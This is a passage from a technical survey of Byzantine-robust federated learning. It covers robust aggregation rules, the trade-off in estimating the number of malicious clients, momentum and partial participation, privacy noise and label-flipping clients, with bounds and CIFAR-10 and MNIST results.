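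However, the bias probably does not fully explain why Huber aggregation fails. According to the formula, the bias grows with the number of attackers, yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 under inner-product manipulation rose from 11.3% with two attackers to 42.2% with four. Wang and colleagues made the attack vectors 3(n − f)/f times as long as the honest mean, so the vectors were less than half as long with four attackers as with two. A clipped update has the same influence at any length beyond τ, so length should matter only through its effect on the starting guess or the choice of radius. The server ran just ten iterations per round, which may have been too few to recover from a starting guess distorted by very long vectors. A better starting guess or radius might therefore fix some of these failures without a new loss function.

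## Defending against more attackers than are present

Most of these rules, including the trimmed mean, Krum and both kinds of mixing, require the number of Byzantine clients, f, as an input. A real server does not know f, so it has to choose a number f̂ to defend against. Theorems often assume that f̂ is at least f. For example, *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* takes as prior knowledge an estimate of the Byzantine fraction that is no smaller than the true value. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, October 2025) works out the consequences of a wrong choice.

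### Guessing too low

Suppose a server with 20 clients uses the trimmed mean with f̂ = 2, but three clients are Byzantine. The honest clients all send 0 and the attackers all send M. The server drops two of the attackers' values and two zeros, then averages the remaining 16 values, which gives M/16. The honest variance is zero and M can be as large as the attackers like, so no finite multiple κ of that variance bounds this error.

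Training can diverge for the same reason. Chen and colleagues give every honest client the loss ½θ², so G = 0, and let the attackers send increasingly large values. The model then diverges from any starting point and with any constant step size, so similar data give no protection when f̂ is too low.

Krum can also fail when f̂ is less than f. For example, with 20 clients, f̂ = 2 and f = 4, the honest clients might send 0 while three attackers send D and the fourth sends D/10. Each honest client's score is then 1.01D² and the fourth attacker's is 0.97D², so Krum selects the fourth attacker's vector, however large D is. The two medians don't use f̂, so setting it too low doesn't affect them. They tolerate any f below n/2, but this tolerance reduces accuracy when there are few attackers or none.

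### The price of caution

The proof of the lower bound on this error generalises the argument for f/(n − 2f). Suppose n − f̂ clients send 0 and f̂ clients send 1. A rule that tolerates f̂ attackers must output 0, since every client that sent 1 may be an attacker.

But perhaps all the ones are honest, and the f actual attackers are among the clients that sent 0. The honest mean is then f̂/(n − f) and the honest variance is f̂(n − f − f̂)/(n − f)². The rule still outputs 0, so

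κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂).

The table gives this bound for 100 clients.

| f̂ | No attackers | 10 attackers | 25 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | – |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

For comparison, picking one honest update at random has an expected squared error equal to the variance, so its ratio is 1. A server that defends against 49 attackers when there are none can therefore do almost as badly as picking one update at random, while the plain mean would make no error.

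*On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) analysed the case with no attackers, and Chen and colleagues later extended the analysis to any f up to f̂. With no attackers, the trimmed mean's κ is exactly f̂/(n − f̂), so no rule that tolerates f̂ attackers has a better worst case. The same formula gives the coordinate-wise median's κ when f̂ is the largest integer below n/2. For 21 clients, this κ is 10/11, or about 0.91. The earlier example, where eleven clients send −1 and ten send +1, has the same ratio, so it is the worst possible case for the median without attackers.

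Assuming too many attackers also does limited harm. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule's κ for f̂ attackers remains valid when there are fewer. This holds because the honest mean is the average of the means of all groups of n − f̂ honest clients, the rule's output is close to each group's mean, and the variance within the groups is on average no larger than the variance among all the honest clients.

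### The constant of 84

Chen and colleagues also prove that some rule achieves

κ ≤ 84f̂/(n − f − f̂),

so the lower bound has the right order for every f̂ below n/2. The rule is Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing, both set to f̂. Mixing turns a coefficient κ into at most 12f̂/(n − f) · (κ + 1), and Krum's κ is at most 6(n − f)/(n − f − f̂). Adding the 1 raises the 6 to at most 7, and 12 times 7 is 84.

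This constant is too large to help a server choose a rule or a value of f̂. With 100 clients, f̂ = 10 and no attackers, the bound is 9.3, far larger than the error from picking an honest client at random. The bound falls below 1 only when there are more than 85 clients for each attacker the server defends against. The trimmed mean's proved bound for the same f̂ is 0.84, and its actual κ without attackers is 0.11. Even Krum without mixing has a smaller proved bound, unless f̂ is below about a fourteenth of the number of honest clients.

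Much of the 84 is probably an artifact of the proof. When f̂ = f, combining the original mixing bound with the tighter Krum bound of Bareilles and colleagues lowers the constant to about 55. The self-tuning clipping rule of Gaucher and colleagues does much better when f̂ is below n/3, with a κ of 0.29 for f̂ = 10.

### From one round to the trained model

The same ambiguity can persist throughout training. Chen and colleagues give f̂ honest clients the loss cG(θ + 1)² and the other honest clients the loss cGθ², where they choose c to make the gradient variance exactly G². The attackers behave like clients of the second kind. In every round n − f̂ clients send the same update, so the rule must follow them. If the model settles, it settles at 0, although the honest average loss is lowest at −f̂/(n − f). In the long run, the squared gradient is at least

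f̂G²/(n − f − f̂),

and the excess loss is at least this amount divided by 2μ. (The theorem excludes one step size for which the model may never move.) With 100 honest clients and f̂ = 25, the floor is 0.33G², all of it due to the defence.

The upper bound on the squared gradient is 90κG², plus a term that vanishes with more rounds. Together with the factor of 84, this leaves a factor of 7,560 between the upper and lower bounds. The 90 comes from an analysis that allows several local steps per round. With one exact gradient per client, the earlier argument for robust gradient descent gives κG² in place of 90κG², so when there are no attackers, the trimmed mean attains the lower bound exactly.

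These results assume a uniform bound G. Under (G, B)-dissimilarity, overestimating the number of attackers can stop training. Suppose all 100 clients are honest, 34 of them have the loss ½θ², and the other 66 have constant losses. The 34 send the gradient θ and the rest send 0, so G = 0 and B² is 1.94. A rule with f̂ = 34 must output 0 in every round, so the model never moves, however far it is from the optimum. The same can happen whenever f̂/n is at least 1/(1 + B²), even with no attackers.

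### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. A parameter α controlled how much the clients' class mixes differed, with smaller values giving greater differences. The server used the trimmed mean with every f̂ from 0 to 7. In some runs all the clients were honest, and in others four sent Gaussian noise. Training lasted 800 rounds for α = 0.1 and 400 for the other settings, and the shorter runs used twice as many local steps per round. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

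| f̂ | No attackers, α = 0.1 | No attackers, α = 1 | No attackers, α = 10 | Four attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 1 | Four attackers, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 74.2 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
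| 7 | 43.4 | 75.0 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 72.5 | 74.0 |

When clients have similar data, overestimating the number of attackers does little harm. At α = 10, setting f̂ = 7 with no attackers loses 2.4 points, while setting f̂ = 3 with four attackers loses 50. A needless defence does much more harm on strongly non-IID data. At α = 0.1, setting f̂ = 7 with no attackers loses 22 points, and more than half of that loss already occurs at f̂ = 2. But underestimating by one is still far worse than overestimating by one, with a loss of 43 points compared with 5.

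At α = 0.1 and f̂ = 4, accuracy is higher with four attackers (54.6%) than with none (48.5%), although the worst-case bound increases with f. This is probably because the attack was crude. The server drops eight of the 16 values in each coordinate. Without attackers, all eight come from honest clients, but noisy attackers supply many of the extreme values, so the server drops fewer honest ones. A subtler attack would probably reverse the order. Only one accuracy is reported per setting, with no measure of variation between runs, so differences of about a point mean little.

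An experiment in *Distributed Byzantine Tolerant Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Era of Big Data* (2019) found a similar asymmetry. Performance fell quickly when the server assumed too few attackers. With 600 training samples per client and fewer than 25 attackers, assuming 25 worked better than assuming 45. Overestimating mattered less when each client had many samples, because the server could discard some information from honest clients and still have enough. More samples would not help in the same way on class-split data, where a discarded client may hold most of the examples of a class.

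### Why estimating f does not remove the cost

A procedure that estimates f from the messages, sets f̂ accordingly and then aggregates is itself an aggregation rule, because it turns n messages into one output. The lower bound therefore applies to it too if it tolerates f̂ attackers with a finite κ. Observing more rounds does not help in the training example above, because the messages are the same whichever clients are honest.

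The server does not know how much honest clients differ. If it did, it could adapt to the actual number of attackers, f, with little added error. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general method for this. Let e(f̂) be the guaranteed error of the rule when it defends against f̂ attackers and no more are present. The server runs the rule for every candidate f̂ and picks the smallest f̂ whose output is within e(f̂) + e(g) of the output for every larger candidate g.

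The error is at most 3e(f), where f is the true number of attackers. The outputs for f and all larger candidates are within their guaranteed errors of the truth, so f passes the test and the server picks f or a smaller candidate. The chosen output is then within 2e(f) of the output for f, which is within e(f) of the truth. A method that is harder to compute reduces the factor from 3 to 2, and Jain and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general.

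For the updates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the trimmed mean returns 22 with f̂ = 0 and 3 with f̂ = 1 or 2. If the server knows that the honest variance is 1.25, the guaranteed errors for f̂ = 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1.8 and 6.7. The outputs 22 and 3 differ by 19, which is more than these errors allow, so the server rejects f̂ = 0 and correctly returns 3. If the server instead allows for the variance of all five updates, 1,522, the guaranteed error for f̂ = 1 rises to 64. A difference of 19 is then acceptable, so the server accepts f̂ = 0 and returns 22, which is the right answer if the client that sent 100 is honest.

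Jain and colleagues prove that no method can adapt when both the corruption level and the spread of the clean data are unknown. In their example, nine tenths of the samples are 0 and the rest are 21ε, where ε is a small permitted error. If the samples at 21ε are corrupt, the clean data have no spread, and the estimate must be within ε of 0. If nothing is corrupt, the estimate must be within ε of the mean, 2.1ε. No estimate satisfies both conditions. The lower bound for f̂ involves the same ambiguity, and with non-IID data the server normally knows neither the corruption level nor the spread.

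This problem also affects methods that detect attackers by clustering. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) scores each client's update with a neural network and notes that a common threshold, the average score, wrongly flags almost half the clients when everyone is honest. On IID data the server could get a reference value for honest scores from the network's training, but on non-IID data it cannot, so *FL-CLEANER* looks for a gap between the scores instead. FLDetector, as described in *FedSECA* (2024), predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and averages the prediction errors over ten rounds. If these errors form more than one cluster, it splits the clients into two groups and keeps the group with the smaller errors. *FLAegis* (2025) also infers the number of clusters from the updates. None of these methods needs f, but they all assume that honest clients look more like one another than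 like attackers, and a mimic attack or a rare class can make that assumption false.

A server could avoid estimating f by always assuming that about half the clients are Byzantine. Wang and colleagues find that their truncated-quadratic rule remains robust under this assumption. However, the assumption shrinks the radius towards the root-mean-square distance between the current guess and the honest updates, so the rule may discard many honest clients. Their bound on κ also grows from 1.0 when the assumed Byzantine fraction is 10% to about 360 when it is 45%.

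### What adaptive methods prove

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, prove that training converges even if the server doesn't know the Byzantine fraction, provided it is below one half. Their rule finds a message that has more than half of all the messages within a distance of T/2, then averages every message within T of it. If no such message exists, the rule returns zero. The server sets T from a known bound on the noise in each honest gradient and chooses its step size from the lengths of the past aggregates, so neither choice requires f.

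This rule avoids the lower bound because it does not satisfy (f, κ)-robustness for any κ. Attackers within T can shift the average even when all the honest clients agree exactly. The error stays small because T is small and shrinks as clients average more samples. But the proof requires every client to sample from the same distribution. In the ±1 example, the rule returns −1 if T is below 2 and the exact mean if T is larger, so the server would again need to know how far honest clients differ. Dorfman and colleagues leave non-IID data to future work and note that applying their method directly would give suboptimal bounds.

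Trusted data at the server can supply the missing information. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) uses a small clean dataset to tolerate even a Byzantine majority, but its theory assumes IID samples. *FedGreed* (2025) tests the clients' models on a trusted dataset and selects those with low loss, without knowing f or how much the clients differ. Its evidence on non-IID data is experimental. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proves convergence for non-convex losses on non-IID data while relaxing the usual limit on the proportion of attackers.

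Chen and colleagues object that trusted samples may resemble the clients' private data, which raises the privacy concern that federated learning is meant to address. If the samples do not resemble the clients' data, a model from an honest client with a rare class can score badly on a loss test because the samples lack that class.

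## Random gradient noise, local steps and absent clients

The error floors and breakdown points discussed so far mostly assume that every client sends an exact gradient in every round. Real clients usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of data, often take several steps before they report, and are frequently offline. Each of these lets attackers do more damage.

Batch noise and differences between clients' data both spread out the honest clients' messages, and the server cannot separate the two effects in a single round. But a client's batch errors are independent from round to round, so they average out over time, while the differences in data remain.

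### How small biases hide in the noise

Suppose 20 clients have the same data, the true gradient is 0.1, and batch noise has a standard deviation of 1. Two of the clients are Byzantine and send −1 in every round. This value doesn't stand out, because about one honest message in seven is lower. The expected average falls from 0.1 to −0.01, so the model drifts in the wrong direction. The trimmed mean does no better, because in most rounds at least two honest messages lie below −1 and the rule drops those instead of the Byzantine ones. In one round, the noise in the average (about 0.2) hides the bias of −0.11. Over 1,000 rounds, the noise averages out to less than 0.01, while the bias stays the same.

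The ALIE attack hides malicious updates within the random variation among honest ones. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, explain that a robust aggregation rule alone cannot stop it, so clients also have to reduce the noise in what they send.

The server also has to track which client sent each message from round to round, which is unnecessary when gradients are exact. Suppose that in every round about a tenth of the messages are 1 and the rest are 0. If the 1s always come from the same two clients, those two may be attackers and the true gradient may be 0. If the 1s come from different clients each time, they are ordinary noise and the true gradient is 0.1. A server that keeps no record of senders cannot distinguish these cases. Islamov and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues that algorithms without such a record cannot guarantee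 convergence.

### What momentum shrinks and what it leaves

With momentum, each client keeps a running average of its gradients and sends that instead:

mᵢ ← β · mᵢ + (1 − β) · gᵢ, with β between 0 and 1.

Each round multiplies the old noise variance by β² and adds (1 − β)²σ², where σ² is the noise variance of one gradient. If the model barely moves, the variance settles at σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β). The differences between clients' expected gradients do not shrink, because the weights in the average sum to 1.

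The table shows the effect when σ² = 100 and the clients' true gradients have a variance of 1. The last column is the squared error that the trimmed mean's bound of κ = 0.84 allows.

| β | Variance from noise | Variance from different data | Allowed squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.88 |

In the example with two attackers, setting β = 0.9 reduces the standard deviation of honest messages from 1 to 0.23. The attackers can then send only about −0.15 if they are to stay as inconspicuous as before. The average is then 0.075, so the model moves in the right direction.

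The drawback of momentum is that it includes gradients computed at older models. It averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds, so a larger β needs smaller steps.

Variance reduction also shrinks the noise. In a common version, a client occasionally computes a gradient on all its data. Between these full computations, it updates its gradient estimate by adding the change in gradient from the old model to the new one, measured on one random batch. When the model has moved little, that change is small, and so is its noise. Otsuka and colleagues point out that such methods tend to perform poorly in deep learning.

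### A lower bound in two parts

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, from March 2025, separates the error that time removes from the error it does not. It measures the expected length of the gradient at the final model and splits it into a floor and a remainder ε. For the worst (f, κ)-robust rule and the worst non-convex problem, the floor is at least of order

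√κ · G,

which is the familiar heterogeneity floor κG² before squaring. Batch noise does not appear in it. To bring the remainder down to ε, each honest client must compute a number of gradients at least of order

LΔ₀κσ²/ε⁴ + LΔ₀σ²/((n − f)ε⁴) + LΔ₀/ε²,

where Δ₀ is the excess loss of the starting model. The last term is the cost of training with exact gradients and no attackers. The middle term is the cost of batch noise when the server can average over all the honest clients. The first is the extra cost of the defence.

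A simple convex case shows why the extra gradients are needed. Let all honest clients have the same data, and let the gradient at the starting model have length 2ε. If each client averages K noisy gradients before it reports, the variance of the honest messages is about σ²/K. Under the guarantee, the rule's output can then differ from their mean by √(κσ²/K). As long as this is at least 2ε, the rule may return 0, which leaves the model unchanged. Each client therefore needs about κσ²/(4ε²) gradients before training can start. The non-convex proof combines on the order of LΔ₀/ε² such obstacles in sequence, so the number of gradients needed grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

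Attackers can therefore slow training when gradients are noisy. The first term is κ(n − f) times the second. This factor is 2.25 with 20 clients, two attackers and the smallest possible κ. It rises to about 112 with 1,000 clients and 100 attackers, because κ stays at 0.125 while the number of honest clients grows. If the fraction of attackers is fixed, recruiting more clients soon stops helping against noise.

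With exact gradients, σ² = 0 and only the last term remains. Under the uniform bound G, robust gradient descent converges at the rate this term gives, up to a constant factor, so attackers cause an error floor but slow training by at most that factor. Whether they can cause a larger slowdown with exact gradients is open only for B > 0.

Like the floor, this bound is for the worst rule with a given κ. For identical data and bounded gradients, an earlier bound by Alistarh and colleagues holds even for the best possible rule. Its extra term in the convex case is proportional to (f/n)² instead of κ. When a tenth of the clients are Byzantine, (f/n)² is 0.01 and κ is 0.125.

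In each stage of the method that matches the non-convex bound, every client adds the penalty L‖θ − θ′‖² to its loss, where θ′ is the previous stage's model. This makes the loss strongly convex and easy to minimise. The clients then average gradients over batches that double in size from one run to the next, while the server aggregates these averages robustly and takes accelerated steps. The number of gradients matches the lower bound except for a logarithm in the last term. The proved floor of 16√5 · √κ · G, or 1,280κG² when squared, has the right order but a large constant.

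Ordinary client momentum is much simpler and does almost as well. Its leading terms depend on ε in the same way, and its floor has the same order. The matching accelerated method has too many settings to tune, so the tests on MNIST used a simpler one, whose proved floor is 210κG² when squared. It beat ordinary momentum in most of the tests, though momentum was competitive when the clients trained a small neural network.

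For strongly convex losses, the upper and lower bounds do not match exactly, although the paper says they do. The upper bound on the floor is √(L/μ) times the lower bound, and the noise terms differ by a factor of (L/μ)^(3/2). For L/μ = 100, these factors are 10 and 1,000.

All these results assume smooth losses, a uniform bound G, and independent, unbiased batch noise with variance at most σ². They also assume that every client takes part in every round and that all honest clients compute their gradients at the same models, which rules out ordinary local steps.

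### Several local steps

Without attackers, local steps provably reduce communication, as Malinovskii (2026) shows for ProxSkip in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*. But they also make honest clients' updates differ more. Each client keeps moving in its own direction, so over H small steps the distance between two clients' updates grows roughly in proportion to H. Batch noise partly cancels, so it grows only as √H. Ten local steps therefore multiply the variance from different data by about 100 and the variance from noise by about 10. Like momentum, local steps leave mainly the spread caused by different data, which does not average out.

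Local steps can also change where training ends, even when every client is honest. Suppose two clients have the losses ½θ² and (3/2)(θ − 1)². The best shared model is θ = 0.75, and training reaches it if each client takes one step per round before averaging. With ten steps of size 0.1 per round, training settles at about 0.60. With unlimited local steps, it settles at 0.5, the midpoint of the two clients' own optima.

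SCAFFOLD, a method for honest clients, corrects this drift with shared correction terms, but Otsuka and colleagues note that Byzantine clients could corrupt those terms. Robust guarantees for local steps exist, such as Chen and colleagues' bound of 90κG².

### When chance gives attackers a majority

A server with many clients usually contacts only a few in each round. Even if only a fifth of all clients are Byzantine, they can outnumber the honest clients in a small sample.

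Take 20 honest and 5 Byzantine clients, and let the server sample each one independently with probability 0.1. The numbers of attackers and honest clients in the sample are then binomial, and

P(more attackers than honest clients) = Σ P(a attackers) · P(fewer than a honest clients) ≈ 0.074,

with the sum over a = 1 to 5. In another 11% of rounds the two groups are equally large, which also defeats every robust rule. The chance of getting through 30 rounds without a Byzantine majority is only about 10%. One such round can be enough to ruin the model, since colluding attackers can make the median return any vector they like.

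Sampling more clients makes a Byzantine majority much less likely. At 50% participation, the probability falls to about 0.05% per round, but sampling that many clients gives up much of the saving in communication.

Malinovskii's method, which first appeared in November 2023, instead limits what a Byzantine majority can do. Clients send the change in their gradient since the previous model. If losses are L-smooth, an honest client's change is at most L times the distance the model has moved, so the server can shorten any longer message to that length. Even if every client in a round is an attacker, they can then shift the result only a little. Otsuka and colleagues object that the method needs large batches or full gradients, and that its error floor grows when few clients take part.

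### Storing the momentum of absent clients

Their own method, delayed momentum aggregation, appeared in September 2025. The server stores the latest momentum from every client and applies the robust rule to all n stored vectors, including those of absent clients. The Byzantine share is then always f/n, whoever happens to be in the sample. If p is the probability of taking part and α sets the weight of new gradients, the update is

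mᵢ ← (1 − αp) · mᵢ + α · gᵢ for a sampled client, and mᵢ ← (1 − αp) · mᵢ for an absent one.

On average, this equals ordinary momentum with β = 1 − αp. Leaving the absent clients' vectors unchanged instead of shrinking them would make the weight on old gradients random and add α²p(1 − p)‖mᵢ‖² to the variance in each round.

For non-IID data under (G, B)-dissimilarity, Otsuka and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls to a floor of order c(f/n)G², where c is a constant of the aggregation rule. The floor is zero if G = 0, as under interpolation, and it does not rise as participation falls. When only a fraction p of the clients compute in each round, the main noise term takes 1/p times as many rounds to reduce to the same level, but the total work stays about the same.

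However, the theorem requires

f/n < 1/(60c(B² + α(1 − p))).

The part with 1 − p arises because sampling makes honest clients look different. Even if their gradients are identical, recently sampled clients have longer stored vectors than the others. For α = 0.9, p = 0.1 and a constant gradient, this adds a variance of about 0.42 times the squared gradient, which acts much like a B² of 0.42. With α = 1, B = 0, p = 0.1 and Otsuka and colleagues' example value of c = 10, the condition allows fewer than one attacker per 540 clients. They call the condition mild because this limit does not shrink to zero with p, but their experiments use far more attackers than it allows.

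Those experiments trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, and 10% participation. For the non-IID runs, the researchers sorted the images by class and split them equally among the honest clients, so two clients shared each class. The server used centred clipping, and added bucketing on non-IID data. Federated averaging and client momentum, which used the same robust rule but stored no vectors, collapsed in the first epoch. Malinovskii's method was tested with momentum, and this version has no convergence proof. It was stable on IID data but erratic on non-IID data, where it sometimes failed. Delayed momentum aggregation reached the highest accuracy in most settings under five attacks, including ALIE and mimicry.

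The method did poorly with some of the other aggregation rules, which Otsuka and colleagues attribute to those rules' breakdown points. They did not test an attack designed to exploit stored momentum. Storage also limits the method, because the server must keep one full vector per client. For ResNet-18, each vector takes about 45 megabytes, so a million phones would require about 45 terabytes.

The method also beat ordinary client momentum on both IID and non-IID data when all 20 clients were honest and half of them took part in each round. When data is split by class, a small sample of clients misses many classes entirely, but the stored vectors keep those classes represented.

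### Clients that report at different speeds

An asynchronous server applies each gradient as it arrives instead of waiting for a round to finish. This avoids delays from slow clients, but a Byzantine client can flood the server with messages. Earlier proofs typically assumed a limit on delays or on the share of messages from attackers.

*Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) removes those assumptions with a method called Throttle. A client's first message in a round has weight 1/n and its later ones 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, so its total weight is at most 1/n + 1/(q − 1) however many messages it sends. Once every client has reported, the server restarts all of them from the current model. A larger q limits flooding more tightly but brings the method closer to waiting for every client.

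The theorem does not cover non-IID data, because it assumes that all clients sample from the same distribution. It also assumes that no gradient has a norm above a fixed bound M. Even under these assumptions, the error has a floor of up to M²f²/(q − 1)², which remains when gradients are exact, so momentum alone could not remove it. In practice, the server would also need some time limit, because a round ends only when every client has reported. Without one, a Byzantine client that stays silent would keep the round open while the weights of all other messages shrink towards zero.

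In tests on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, Throttle was more accurate overall than the other methods under flooding, even when attackers sent 94% of the messages. Under one form of inner-product manipulation, it reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 96% for a method that uses momentum.

### Noise added for privacy

Gradients can reveal private data, so clients sometimes add random noise to them. Under local differential privacy, each client limits its update to a maximum length and adds Gaussian noise before sending it. Changing one record can then change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^η, apart from a small failure probability. A smaller privacy budget η means stronger privacy and more noise.

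Unlike batch noise, this noise does not average out over a longer training run. Every message reveals a little more, so to keep the same η over T rounds, the noise variance must grow in proportion to T, which cancels the benefit of averaging.

Islamov and colleagues proved in March 2026 that a method with momentum on both the clients and the server can handle this noise and Byzantine clients together. Up to logarithms, the average squared gradient is at most of order A(R + R^(2/3)), with

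R = √d/(η√(n − f)) + √(κd)/η + √κ,

where d is the number of parameters. The factor A depends on the starting loss, the batch noise and the differences between clients at the starting model. The first term of R is the cost of privacy and the last is the cost of attackers. The middle term is the cost of having both, and more honest clients do not reduce it if κ stays the same.

For a model with a million parameters, 10,000 honest clients, η = 8 and κ = 0.125, the three terms are about 1.25, 44 and 0.35. Since A is at least of the order of the squared gradient that training may start with, the bound is useful only when R is well below 1. Adding clients could make the first term arbitrarily small, but the second would stay at about 44.

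The result covers non-IID, non-convex problems under unusually weak assumptions. The losses must be smooth, and the batch noise must not have heavy tails. The clients' differences need to be bounded only at the starting model, where a finite bound always exists. But the last term of R leaves an error floor even if all the clients hold identical data. A separate theorem for the case without privacy noise gives the usual floor of order κG². Islamov and colleagues leave tightening the general bound to future work.

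In MNIST tests with 20 honest clients, the method matched or beat two alternatives under the inner-product manipulation attack. In both the theorem and the tests, every client takes part in every round. Sampling only some clients would normally strengthen privacy, because an observer would not know who took part, but it would also bring back rounds in which attackers are the majority.

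## Clients with wrong labels: when plain averaging does better

A client that follows the protocol on wrongly labelled data can do only limited damage in one round, whereas a Byzantine client can send messages of any size. Peng and colleagues proved in 2024 that the plain mean can have a lower error floor than robust rules against clients with wrong labels if the honest clients' data differ enough. Their longer 2025 version extends the result to noisy gradients with client momentum.

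### How far wrong labels can move a gradient

Softmax regression gives each of K classes its own weight vector θₖ and predicts class k with a probability pₖ proportional to the exponential of θₖ · x. For an example with input x and label y, the gradient for the weights of class k is

(pₖ − 1) · x if k = y, and pₖ · x otherwise.

The label only determines which class's gradient has the input x subtracted from it. Changing a label from 3 to 6 adds x to the gradient for class 3 and subtracts x from the gradient for class 6. The change has length √2‖x‖, whatever the current model is. A client that mislabels all its data can therefore shift its own gradient by at most √2 times the length of its longest input.

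As before, A is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest mean, over all models. Let ξ be the same quantity for honest clients. For inputs without negative entries, such as pixel brightnesses, Peng and colleagues prove that A and ξ are both at most 2r√K, where r is the length of the longest average input of any client. If each honest client holds one class that no other honest client has, they also prove that

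ξ ≥ (1 − 1/(n − f)) · (1 − 1/K) · r.

In this extreme case, A is at most a constant times ξ if poisoned and honest clients have inputs of similar size. With ten classes and nine honest clients, the constant is about 8, so the bound allows A² to be over 60 times ξ². The values measured during training were much closer together.

### The error floors

The honest gradients add up to n − f times their mean ḡ. If the server averages all n messages, its error is therefore

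(1/n) · Σ (g̃ᵢ − ḡ), summed over the gradients g̃ᵢ of the f poisoned clients.

Each term has length at most A, so the error is at most δA, where δ = f/n. With exact gradients, the earlier argument for robust gradient descent then gives an error floor of δ²A². (Peng and colleagues' own theorems multiply the floors of the mean and the robust rules by the same factor, 10 for exact gradients and 15 with momentum.)

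For robust rules, they bound the error by ρ times the distance from the honest mean to the farthest honest message, which gives a floor of order ρ²ξ². κ is instead defined by comparing the squared error with the average squared distance. One unusual honest client can determine ξ², but its squared distance has a weight of only 1/(n − f) in the variance. A floor expressed in ξ² can therefore shrink like δ², although κ cannot shrink faster than δ.

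The table sets A = ξ = 1. It includes FABA, a rule that drops the message farthest from the current average, repeats this until it has dropped f messages, and averages the rest. The last two columns include the constants from the proofs for ten clients with exact gradients.

| Rule | Order of the floor | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.1, with constants | δ = 0.4, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
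| Mean | δ²A² | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 4 | 1.3 | 216 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | no guarantee | 0.08 | no guarantee |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Lower bound, any algorithm | δ² · min(A², ξ²) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Without constants, the trimmed mean looks almost as good as the mean at δ = 0.1, but its proof adds a factor of 9 times the number of honest clients or the number of parameters, whichever is smaller. The bound on κ from Allouah and colleagues lowers the trimmed mean's figures to 0.84 and 36. These are still upper bounds, so the rule may do much better in practice.

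At δ = 0.4, though, a tighter proof could not make a robust rule's guarantee match the mean's. Suppose four of ten clients send 1 and six send 0. As in the earlier lower bound on κ, a rule that tolerates four Byzantine clients must output 0. But the honest clients may be the four that sent 1 and two of those that sent 0, in which case the honest mean, A and ξ are all 2/3. The robust rule is then off by 2/3, a squared error of ξ². The plain mean outputs 0.4 and is off by about 0.27, a squared error of 0.16ξ².

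If the six zeros come from honest clients, ξ is zero and A is 1. The robust rule is then exactly right, while the mean is still off by 0.4. The mean therefore does worse when honest clients agree, as with IID data, and it can do better when honest clients differ from one another about as much as the poisoned clients differ from them.

The proof of the lower bound uses the same ambiguity. Peng and colleagues give f clients one label and the others a second label, so that the server cannot tell which clients are mislabelled. The gradients of the two possible honest average losses differ by δ · min(A, ξ) at every model, so no model can make both gradients small. The bound holds for every algorithm that does not know in advance which clients are honest. When A is at most ξ, the mean's floor is within a factor of eight of the bound.

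The theorem for the mean holds for any δ below 1, even with a poisoned majority, but its guarantee may then be very weak. In softmax regression, the squared gradient never exceeds Kr². If A is as large as its proved bound of 2r√K, the floor reaches this maximum at δ = ½.

### Ten clients, one of them poisoned

Peng and colleagues tested the rules with nine honest clients and one poisoned client. They trained softmax regression and a small two-layer network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The poisoned client either changed each label b to 9 − b or replaced it with the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. One of the rules, LFighter, was designed to defend against flipped labels. It clusters the gradients and discards the smaller, denser cluster.

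On IID data, nearly every rule performed almost as well as training without an attack, but the mean was visibly the worst for softmax regression. On mildly non-IID data, FABA and LFighter did best for softmax regression, while the mean matched them on CIFAR-10. When each client held one class, every rule did worse than training without an attack, and the mean had the highest accuracy in all three tasks. The trimmed mean failed on both neural networks. The measured ξ rose as the clients' data became less alike and came close to A in the one-class split, as the theory requires.

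That split favours the mean for another reason. With ten classes and ten clients, the poisoned client has the only images of its class. No rule can learn the correct label for that class, which lowers accuracy by about ten points. But the wrong labels don't conflict with any honest client's data, so under plain averaging the model can learn the wrong label for one class and still recognise the other nine.

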